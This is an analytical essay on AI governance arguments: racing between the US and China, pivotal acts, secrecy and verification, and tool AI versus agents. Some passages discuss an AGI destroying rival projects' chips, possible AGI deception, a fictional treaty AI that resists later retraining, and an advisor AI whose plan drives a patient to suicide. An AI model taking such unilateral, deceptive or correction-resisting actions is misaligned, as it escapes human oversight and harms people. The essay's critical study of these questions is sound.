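Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, hoped to make the character of its first builders irrelevant. If every team would build an AI with the same fair goals, it would hardly matter which team succeeded. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The programmers would have no larger vote than anyone else. They would write only the starting procedure, and if people's extrapolated wishes opposed it, the system would replace itself or shut down. In a heading quoted in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), Yudkowsky also advised designers to avoid giving people a motive to fight over that procedure.

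Yudkowsky considers an objector who says that fairness means letting a man called Dennis own the world. He replies that even a selfish person who can't replace Dennis's name with their own should want the programmers to ignore such claims. This is a good reply to almost everybody except a government that is close to winning the race, because that government can put its own name in. Yudkowsky also concedes that the choice of starting procedure matters a lot, since different definitions of what people want may lead to different results. So there would still be a reason to fight over that choice, and Hibbard complains that the proposal discounts the politics that would come before such an AI existed.

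Suppose China builds the first superintelligence, and its leader orders it to switch off the American power grid until Washington accepts Chinese rule over Taiwan. An AI aligned to humanity would refuse, and it might go on to provide cures and cheap energy to Americans and Chinese alike, in which case the United States would have lost little except prestige. If the AI were aligned to its operator instead, it would obey. It could produce just as many cures and just as much energy, but Americans would get only what the leader chose to give them.

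The AI that refused the Chinese leader would also refuse an American president who wanted to do the same to Shanghai. It might be stronger than any army, but no government could direct it against an enemy, so a government that expected to build one would have no military reason to hurry. But advocates of racing want an AI that will win wars for their side, so by "aligned" they must mean aligned to its operator. A critic who accepts that definition, then says a rival's aligned AI would look after everyone, has changed the meaning of the word. That version of the argument fails the test of *same meaning* and doesn't support any conclusion about the race.

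Alexander's version survives because he lets the ruler give the orders and adds a premise about what rulers are like. His opponents have not granted that premise, so he has to defend it. Rulers have repressed people out of fear of revolt, but also out of religious conviction or for revenge, and wealth doesn't remove those last two motives. Fear also restrains rulers, and one with an obedient superintelligence would no longer have to worry that soldiers or officials might refuse an order. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that an aligned AI able to dominate humanity would concentrate power as never before, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. That would apply to an American winner too.

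Who controls the technology matters a great deal. Alexander judges three men who were prominent when he wrote, and he admits that some ideologues would fail even his low standard. Whoever controls a superintelligence might also stay in power for a very long time or pass it on to somebody worse, so someone who trusts Xi not to be a sadist still has to trust his successors.

### What growth cannot supply

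Abundance would not end every conflict, even under a decent ruler. In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), the philosopher Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. In an earlier paper, *What is a positional good?* (2025), Tyssedal recovers a definition from a 1976 book by Fred Hirsch. A positional good in this sense is a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

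Some of these goods, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by the old masters, are physically scarce. Others are scarce for social reasons, since a status symbol is worthless once everybody has it and few leaders enjoy sharing their position. As people get richer, the supply of these goods stays the same, so they bid up the price or spend more years qualifying for the same few jobs, and much of the extra effort is wasted. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* predicts something similar after superintelligence, with housing absorbing much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries.

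Alexander partly concedes the point when he predicts that people will compete for the star systems closest to Earth. Drexler says that growth can soften rivalry over status, because the poorest could live very well even if the rich stayed far ahead. But he says the desire for power over other people "remains problematic".

This is a particular problem for governments, because much of what they fight over is positional. Only one country can be the most powerful, for example. Engineers with a superintelligence might build a thousand new islands, but they could not give both Beijing and Taipei the final say over Taiwan. Such conflicts give governments other reasons to want to build AI first, and greater wealth would not remove them.

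### How bad is second place?

So coming second would have a disadvantage, and Alexander's conclusion allows for that. He says only that who rules after a superintelligence arrives makes too small a difference to be worth risking everyone's survival.

Some invented numbers show how much this more modest claim requires. Suppose the United States values its own aligned superintelligence at 100, China's at *v*, and a disaster at 0. If it works carefully, it has an even chance of coming first, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If it rushes, its chance of coming first rises to 80 percent, but the risk of disaster doubles to 20 percent. The expected values are:

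- working carefully: 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5*v*) = 45 + 0.45*v*
- rushing: 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2*v*) = 64 + 0.16*v*

Working carefully is better if *v* is more than about 66. Americans could therefore lose a third of what they hoped for by coming second and still be right not to rush. The argument does quite well on the test of *degree* if rushing adds this much danger. If rushing raised the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, *v* would have to be more than about 96.

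Timing is a bigger problem. The value of *v* depends on what kind of AI China builds, and nobody can test the finished system until long after the United States has to decide whether to race. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence would be worth 100 to Americans if it were aligned to humanity and 20 if it were aligned to its operator. For its expected value to reach 66, Americans would have to be at least 57.5 percent sure that it would be aligned to humanity. People who think China wants superintelligence as a weapon are unlikely to be that confident. China could promise to build the safer kind, but an American inspector would have trouble telling the two kinds apart, and the Chinese engineers might not be sure themselves.

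So the sharing has to start before the winner is known, because afterwards the winner has no need to agree to anything. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them in advance.

One such agreement would use a third kind of AI, aligned to the terms of a deal rather than to one operator or to humanity at large. A comment on *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* cites an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which the United States and China jointly design a system called Consensus-1. Its first priority is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders or retraining it gets later. Such an AI might make second place tolerable, and it would be less demanding to build than the one in Yudkowsky's plan, because the engineers would not have to work out what all of humanity wants. But each country would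 have to be sure that the other had not hidden a loyalty in the design. The forecast illustrates why this matters, since in one version the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one is not.

The *remaining cases* include countries and companies outside any deal. Even if everybody can live with the first superintelligence, somebody else may later build a ruthless one. Rendall and colleagues warn that competitors who do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, which may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

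### Burning everyone else's chips

The first team could deal with this danger by stopping everybody else. A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with a powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard the case for such an act from dozens of people. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, breaks it into three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
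2. If the first team to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first team should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and accepts the second with one change: "the world", not the team, lets the other projects continue. He rejects the third because a team with an AGI need not stop those projects alone. Even before it has AGI, the team will probably develop abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible. It can demonstrate these to them, and they can then help to bring in regulation. Powerful AI thus makes both lawful action and force easier, and if lawful action can stop the dangerous projects, there is no reason to use force.

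Critch defines force broadly. It includes hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, making threats, and using AI-generated mass media campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means. This rules out much of what a very persuasive AI could do. If the first team's AI talked every parliament into a ban, that would be close to a pivotal act. Critch's alternative therefore relies mainly on honest evidence, and people may find even that threatening. Suppose a company shows officials that its AI can break into any data centre in the world. The company may mean this as a warning about AI in general, but a foreign government is likely to wonder whether its own data centres are next. Using outside inspectors and an isolated copy of a network would make the demonstration less alarming.

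Critch also argues that a team does harm merely by planning a pivotal act. It has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. Some of these employees will leave and tell others about the plan. Competitors who hear that the team means to destroy their equipment will be afraid, work faster and take more risks. If so, the plan makes an unsafe AGI more likely, which is what it was supposed to prevent. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the plan should worry the team's own boss, because employees who would attack other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

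Critch has no cases on which to test these predictions about how people would react, but they are plausible because the threatened companies would have the same motive as a state that expects its rival's superintelligence to disarm it. The effect would be smaller if the competitors were already racing as fast as they could. A team that thought of the plan only at the last minute would also avoid most of this effect, though it would have had less time to get the plan right.

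### What the defenders answer

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, which Critch quotes, gives burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, as an example of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky considers something so drastic because time may be short. If one company holds back, he warns, another could destroy the world six months later, and an open-source group could do it a year later. Regulation might well take longer. If other projects have, say, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in any given month, the risk is 26 percent over six months of talks on regulation and 71 percent over two years. A forcible shutdown with a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster would be riskier than six months of talks but less risky than two years.

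Critch's best answer on timing is that the talks can begin early. A team can show officials something alarming before it has a finished AGI, so the two years may be largely over before the danger peaks. This works only if weaker systems alarm people enough, and the defenders doubt that they will.

One reader of Critch's post called this doubt the biggest crux of the dispute. The reader wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which they are worried about extinction and most organisations are not. Telling them that it is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't get the UN to care, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, where a team with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. It also explains why the two camps misunderstand each other, since the defenders see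 themselves as good engineers with no political influence.

The defenders have promised only an AI that can wreck hardware, and such an AI may not be able to change a government's mind, so they are not contradicting themselves. Critch's argument therefore needs the further claim that an AI powerful enough to defeat every company and army guarding its chips would also be impressive enough to convince the people who run those companies and armies. It would very likely convince them that it is powerful. But an official who believes that may decide to seize it or to build a bigger one. Demonstrations are good evidence that AI can do dangerous things, but much weaker evidence that nobody could control it. On the test of *degree*, then, demonstrations may persuade governments to act without persuading them to stop.

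The defenders' third answer is that "safe" may mean something different in the two halves of Critch's argument. An AI might be safe enough to carry out one narrow task and then switch off, but not safe enough to advise governments for years on every subject. Testers can check a narrow system more thoroughly, and it has fewer chances to mislead anyone. If the defenders promise only that an AI will be safe for a narrow task, a critic who assumes it will also be safe as a long-term adviser fails the test of *same meaning*.

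This is a good objection to handing policy over to an AI. It doesn't work against demonstrations, because people can do the explaining while the AI performs in a closed test. Destroying the world's AI chips is narrow only in its goal, since the AI would have to find hardware in dozens of countries and get past the people guarding it, some of whom have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky himself insists that any act strong enough to work would be too strong to be safe. Critch warns that an AGI directing such an attack might be deceptive in ways that nobody understands. A team that trusts its AI to carry out this attack should also trust it to perform in a laboratory with inspectors watching.

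### Who gets to use force

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests electromagnetic pulses that need no nuclear explosion. Such emergencies are the *remaining cases*, which persuasion cannot resolve, and he accepts that somebody has to be able to use force in them. But he thinks the companies that build AGI should not be the ones planning to do so.

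In the follow-up, Critch imagines an "AI immune system", a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Because several states and companies would build different parts of it, no single team would have to change the whole world at once, and nobody would need to fear that a team was about to do so.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this was vaguer but no less frightening. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

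He is right that Critch's alternative still involves coercion, since someone has to enforce a ban on dangerous AI against people who disagree with it. But it matters who authorises the force. When several governments have to agree, one team's mistake about whether its own AI is safe, or whether a competitor's is dangerous, is less likely to lead to an attack. Requiring agreement also causes delay, and it lets a government block a necessary attack as well as a bad one.

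Defenders may also want to act alone because they distrust governments as much as competing companies. A state that took over the power to shut down AI projects might close its rivals' projects and keep its own. This is a serious worry, but it applies at least as strongly to a company that answers to no voters and plans to keep the only AGI in the world.

The hardest case for both sides is a nuclear-armed country that will not join. In the discussion below Critch's follow-up, one reader asked another whether such a network would fire on a rogue AI in China or Russia without their governments' agreement. Those governments would probably regard a strike as an act of war, whether one company or twenty countries had built the emitters. Without such strikes, though, the network would not cover some of the places where a dangerous AI is most likely to be built.

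## Does safe or powerful AI need to be kept secret?

Nobody can stop a dangerous AI project without knowing about it, and the people who run such projects often have reasons to hide things. They may want to hide any of the following:

- The *existence* of the project, including its size and how far it has got.
- The *safety evidence*, meaning the test results and internal records behind a claim about how dangerous a system is.
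- The *weights and methods*, which would let somebody else copy the system. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Critics of secrecy often start from developers' own claims that their technology is either extremely powerful or safe. But a good argument against hiding a project's existence may not justify publishing the model's weights.

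### Bohr and the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the American and British project to build an atomic bomb. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, and he later published much of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He thought the bomb would completely change warfare, so he expected other countries to compete for it. Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He expected the advantage to be temporary because the project had turned out smaller than people had feared, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the bomb's material.

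Countries would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another to prevent a secret competition. Bohr thought they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security. He wanted the side with the lead to make the offer early, because an offer made when its rivals were well into their own preparations would look like an attempt at coercion.

At first, Bohr wanted only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb existed before anyone used it, according to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Early talks would not need to reveal technical secrets, since governments could discuss what they would do if possibilities physicists already understood in outline came true. By March 1945 he was asking for much more, including full access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise.

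Churchill met Bohr in May 1944, while preparing for D-Day, and hardly let him explain himself. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August. But when he and Churchill met at Hyde Park in September, they rejected telling the world. In their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they demanded "the utmost secrecy" and called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

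Secrecy also made it harder for the two governments to consider the idea properly. Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. A few days later he discussed Bohr with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records the impression that Bohr wanted Britain and America to control the bomb after the war and keep the peace with it. This was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush told the president that he favoured disclosing almost everything about the project once the war ended.

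Telling the Soviet Union that the project existed would have done little harm. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the Russians had known about it since 1942, and that Bohr was aware of this. But the news might also have achieved little for the same reason. Bohr hoped that openness would create trust, but a government that already had spies in the project could have accepted the news and carried on as before.

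The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so Bohr was right that the lead would be short. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr expected such projects to become easier for a nation than they did. Bohr's argument shows that secrecy was a poor way to keep a monopoly. Openness, though, would have prevented the arms race only if Stalin had preferred a shared guarantee to a Soviet bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had never accepted that he would.

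### Spies and missiles

Katzke and Futerman use the power of superintelligence to make a different argument against secrecy. They argue that an American project wouldn't give the United States the safe lead it wants. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the research and keep up. If it can't, it will fall behind and have a reason to attack.

Measures to keep spies out would have drawbacks and might still fail. A project could cut its computers off from outside networks and watch its staff closely, but the best researchers might refuse to work there. It might also have to concentrate its work in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Spies could still bribe or blackmail staff, or find some who sympathise with the other side. Katzke and Futerman point out that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project.

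A spy may get only some of the secrets, or get them late, but the dilemma allows only for spying that fully succeeds or fully fails. Suppose China steals each American model three months after the Americans finish it and makes no progress of its own. If capability doubles every year, the newest American model is only about 1.2 times as capable as the stolen one, but if it doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. If progress is as fast as Katzke and Futerman expect, China may fall behind even with very good spies.

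This weakens the claim that spying destroys the lead, but it doesn't make racing safer. China would still be falling behind, and its spies could tell it how fast. The racing country is safest if China steals enough to keep hoping it can catch up but not enough to win, and no security service can arrange that. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, a country could spend heavily and take large risks for a lead of a few months.

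The two halves of the dilemma concern different secrets. China keeps up by stealing weights and methods, but it could consider an attack just from knowing that the project exists. The United States would avoid the dilemma if it could hide the project's existence as well as its weights and methods, but huge data centres make that unlikely. Publishing the weights would not solve the problem either, since it would end the US lead and give everyone else a dangerous system.

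### What an inspector needs to see

Katzke and Futerman want countries to agree not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement faces the usual problem that inspections expose military secrets. Ideally, an inspection would reveal only whether a country was keeping the agreement, but an inspector who checks that a base has no forbidden weapons will usually see which weapons it does have.

Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence. Satellites can already see large data centres, so using them to check an agreement would reveal nothing new. Governments could keep the computers that train large models separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and chips that report how people use them could detect some of what these methods miss. Countries might also tolerate a few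 leaks, because they would gain so much by avoiding the race.

A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not what its computers are doing. Bohr had an easier case because making the material for a bomb required unusual factories that inspectors could recognise. A company might build an enormous data centre to answer customers' questions and later use it to train a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer that only a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. If smaller data centres became enough for such a project, inspectors would have to look inside many more buildings and would see more secrets as a result.

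### If a model is safe, why hide the evidence?

Another argument starts from a developer's claim that its model is safe. The critic says that if the claim is true, the evidence can only reassure people, so the developer has no reason to hide it. A drug company that says its painkiller is safe should publish its trial results, which it can do without publishing the formula.

The argument works well against a company that hides safety evidence because it looks bad. But a company with a safe model may also have good reason to keep some evidence secret. To explain why the model is unlikely to misbehave, the company may have to describe how it trained the model or how it monitors for misconduct. Competitors could copy the training method, and someone trying to misuse the model could look for gaps in the monitoring.

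Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader case against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He warned that secrecy would leave the problem of controlling the system to a few people inside the company, without most outside experts' help. It would also help those few gain great power before the public noticed. His argument doesn't depend on the developer saying that its model is safe, because it rests on the chance that insiders are wrong or will abuse their position. A company that admits it might be wrong about safety therefore has more reason to listen to him than one that claims to be certain.

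Anthropic's dealings with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how difficult it can be to decide what to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data and could redact anything that was not public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on hidden material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

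This case is more complicated than a company calling its model safe and hiding the proof, because the assessment was about the speed of research. It is unusually hard to share evidence of that speed without revealing the methods that produced it. A competitor who learns which method saved the most time knows what to try next. People who fear a race also have reason not to want every company to learn which method that was.

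But the hidden evidence also matters to claims about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other internal data, so readers with only the public documents cannot check much of its reasoning.

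The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding the report makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. On the same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

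Byrne's request is a good example of an internal critique. Anthropic's stated reason is an argument against publishing the evidence, but competitors would learn nothing from a committee that kept it secret. Anthropic can answer that committees leak. If 20 members and staff read the report, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent. With two expert readers, it is only about 2 percent. So the risk of leaks is a reason to limit the number of readers, but a weak reason to refuse the committee altogether.

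Companies have already shared evidence on such terms. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, none of the four hid anything important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

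These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. METR can tell the public that important evidence is missing but cannot make a company release it. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment of the hidden evidence. A second evaluator with the same access would be a useful check and would reveal far less to competitors than publication would.

### Letting AI check the treaty

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. This points to another argument against secrecy. If AI is as capable and reliable as its developers say, it could inspect a data centre, study everything inside and report only whether the owner had broken the rules. Countries would no longer need to keep inspectors out to protect their secrets.

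For this argument to work, each country would need to know that the inspecting AI had no hidden loyalty, as they would with the treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027*. An American AI in a Chinese data centre might send home more than whether China was complying, and a Chinese one might cover up a violation. Countries also want to inspect advanced projects before they succeed, but an AI good enough to inspect them may not exist until one of them has. In the meantime, the same progress in AI could help a government hide a project, for instance by reducing the number of chips needed to train powerful systems.

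The tools available in 2026 are much more limited. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced an answer. It relies on mathematics rather than on trust in an AI inspector. The provider first commits to a particular model, as if sealing it in an envelope, and can then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Each proof is a zkSNARK, which is short and can convince a checker that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Anthropic says such proofs could help check whether companies obey rules on the pace of AI development.

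This comes close to the ideal inspection for the one question it answers. The main obstacle is overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, models use only part of the model on each piece of text.) Checkers could reduce the overhead by asking for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a provider gives a million answers and secretly uses a different model for 1 percent of them. Proofs for a random thousand answers would almost certainly expose the swap, and would add only 7 to 9.5 percent to the overall overhead. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the checker will choose.

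However, FlashProve could not enforce a ban on superintelligence. It can show that a known company used the model it said it used, but not what else the company is training or whether a government has a secret data centre. A treaty would still depend on satellites, inspectors and informants to find that out.

### Why the weights are different

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without its weights. In September 2026 METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, before its release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. It also gave METR ten working days to test the model online, with the model's reasoning visible. METR had to trust that it was testing the right model, which a proof like FlashProve's could confirm. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, so the arrangement was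 far from fully independent, but publishing the weights would not have fixed that.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over who can use it. Anthropic kept that control over an earlier model in the same series, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. The restrictions did not contradict Anthropic's claims about safety, because it had not said that the model would be safe in everyone's hands. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic could have published more test results to settle such doubts, as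 long as it held back working attacks on unfixed flaws.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could enforce these safeguards because it ran the model on computers it controlled. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could not take the copy back if it later discovered a danger.

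A developer who says its model is safe may mean only while the developer runs and monitors it. That claim is a good reason to show outsiders the evidence, including evidence about the monitoring. A critic who concludes that the developer should also publish the weights has changed the meaning of "safe", so the argument fails the test of *same meaning*. The argument would succeed against a developer who claimed that the model was harmless no matter who had it or what they did to it.

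Bohr's case for openness doesn't extend to a model's weights either, even though he wanted countries to share their scientific discoveries in full. A country that knew how to build a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, and inspectors could watch the factories that produced them. The weights of a finished model are much closer to the bomb than to the physics, because a thief can copy them without building anything. Inspectors could still watch the chips needed to run a very large model, but running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, though still a lot.

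## Does AI good enough to act alone need to act alone?

Even a developer that keeps its model's weights private has to decide what the model may do without asking anyone. AI companies promise cures, discoveries and expert advice, and they are building agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks to reach a goal. Critics argue that the promised benefits come from what the AI knows. A system that only answers questions could tell a chemist which molecule to try, and the chemist could do the rest. In that case, the hope of a cure is not a reason to let the AI act in the world.

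An AI can act alone in a weak sense, by working unsupervised, or in a stronger sense, by changing things outside its computer without asking. An AI that searches for a proof for three days need only do the first, while a program that spends real money trading shares without asking does the second. Critics of agents mostly fear the stronger kind of independence, but much of the evidence that agents are useful concerns the weaker kind.

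### Google Maps and the last instruction

Holden Karnofsky proposed what he called "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the institute, where Yudkowsky and others hoped to design a superhuman AI with safe goals. He thought that releasing such an AI to reshape the world would be reckless. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people alive had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent.

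His alternative was modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a tool as a program with two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the existing data.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user.

An agent's first instruction is also to work out the best action, but its second is to carry that action out. All the intelligence is in the first instruction. So anyone who claims that an AI can work out the best action has already granted that it could display that action and stop. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend what to collect, and people can drop a stage of human review once the tool has proved reliable.

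Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that the second instruction is much harder to write than it looks. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell a player to move a pawn, but its reason for the move was a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

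Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but the AI would then have to choose among explanations by predicting their effect on the reader, which is already a way of steering the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The program records this as a complete success because the disease is gone at no cost.

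This shows that a safe adviser is hard to build, but an adviser still has one safeguard that an agent lacks, because a person decides whether to follow its plans and can ask for a second opinion first. The cancer example is less worrying than it sounds, because chemists can make the protein and test it like any new drug. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest where no such test exists, as with advice on how to run a country.

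### Leaving out one ingredient

Karnofsky would remove the power to act, but other writers have looked for different things to limit. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested that general intelligence could consist of many AI services, each with its own job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of Google Translate, which might improve until it translated poetry perfectly but would still only translate. Drexler's model still allows for people building agents. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated".

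In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, which is how he describes AGI. He argues that tools without the full combination can deliver the medical and scientific benefits. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general adviser leaves the acting to people, so neither has all three properties. This makes the critic's case easier, because a defender of AGI must name a benefit that requires all three together, rather than an example of useful autonomy in a narrow machine.

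*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels. At the lowest, a program only prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses which existing function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to keep going and what to do next. At the highest, it writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, find that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. An inaccurate model that only prints text gives one wrong answer, but in a multi-step agent the first error can spoil every later step.

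They accept that usefulness also grows with each level, but they want developers to stop short of the top one. Their definition of that level includes writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and the scope of their argument depends heavily on how that phrase is read. An agent that writes and tests programs inside a sealed computer may have wide freedom in the code it writes while having almost no effect on anything outside. It is not obvious that their argument covers such an agent, or that it should.

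### A scientist without goals

The most detailed design for a non-agent is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through its answers.

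It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is, with each extra bit of length halving the theory's initial weight. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

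Suppose the risk of a new drug is 1 percent under a theory with a weight of 0.6, and 50 percent under a rival theory with a weight of 0.4. The machine calculates the overall risk as 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 21 percent. An ordinary AI system might rely on the first theory alone and classify the drug as safe.

Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody rewards it for what happens after it answers. It treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, so it can explain a liar's words without learning to lie. It keeps no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for short theories to eliminate hidden agendas, because a theory that takes ten more bits to write down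 starts out 1,024 times less likely.

Scientist AI could still help with experiments by suggesting the ones most likely to settle which theory is right. People would carry them out, and the results would go back into the data. The design is thus a direct response to the claim that discovery needs an agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument further by proving that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also lists requirements for converting ordinary text into labelled evidence but gives no finished method. So Scientist AI has trouble with the test of *timing*, since companies already sell capable agents and the full alternative is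 still a plan.

The 2026 design also allows some agency. Where a task needs it, for example "for creative thought", engineers would put it in separate code that they can inspect, and the predictor would block any step that looked too harmful. On this view some benefits do need an agent, which is a more modest claim than critics of agents usually make. The design still keeps the goals out of the most intelligent part of the system.

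### Choosing what to learn

The essayist Gwern gives the fullest case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that an agent can match any tool, because it can always confine itself to answering questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. This argument is about performance, not safety, and it depends on the agent having enough experience to learn when acting is useless.

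Gwern also argues, more originally, that agents become more intelligent because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Finding that dose to within a milligram takes about a thousand tests if doses are picked at random, but only ten if each test halves the remaining range. More generally, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed for an error rate of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε). Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program that reached professional strength at the board game Go by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

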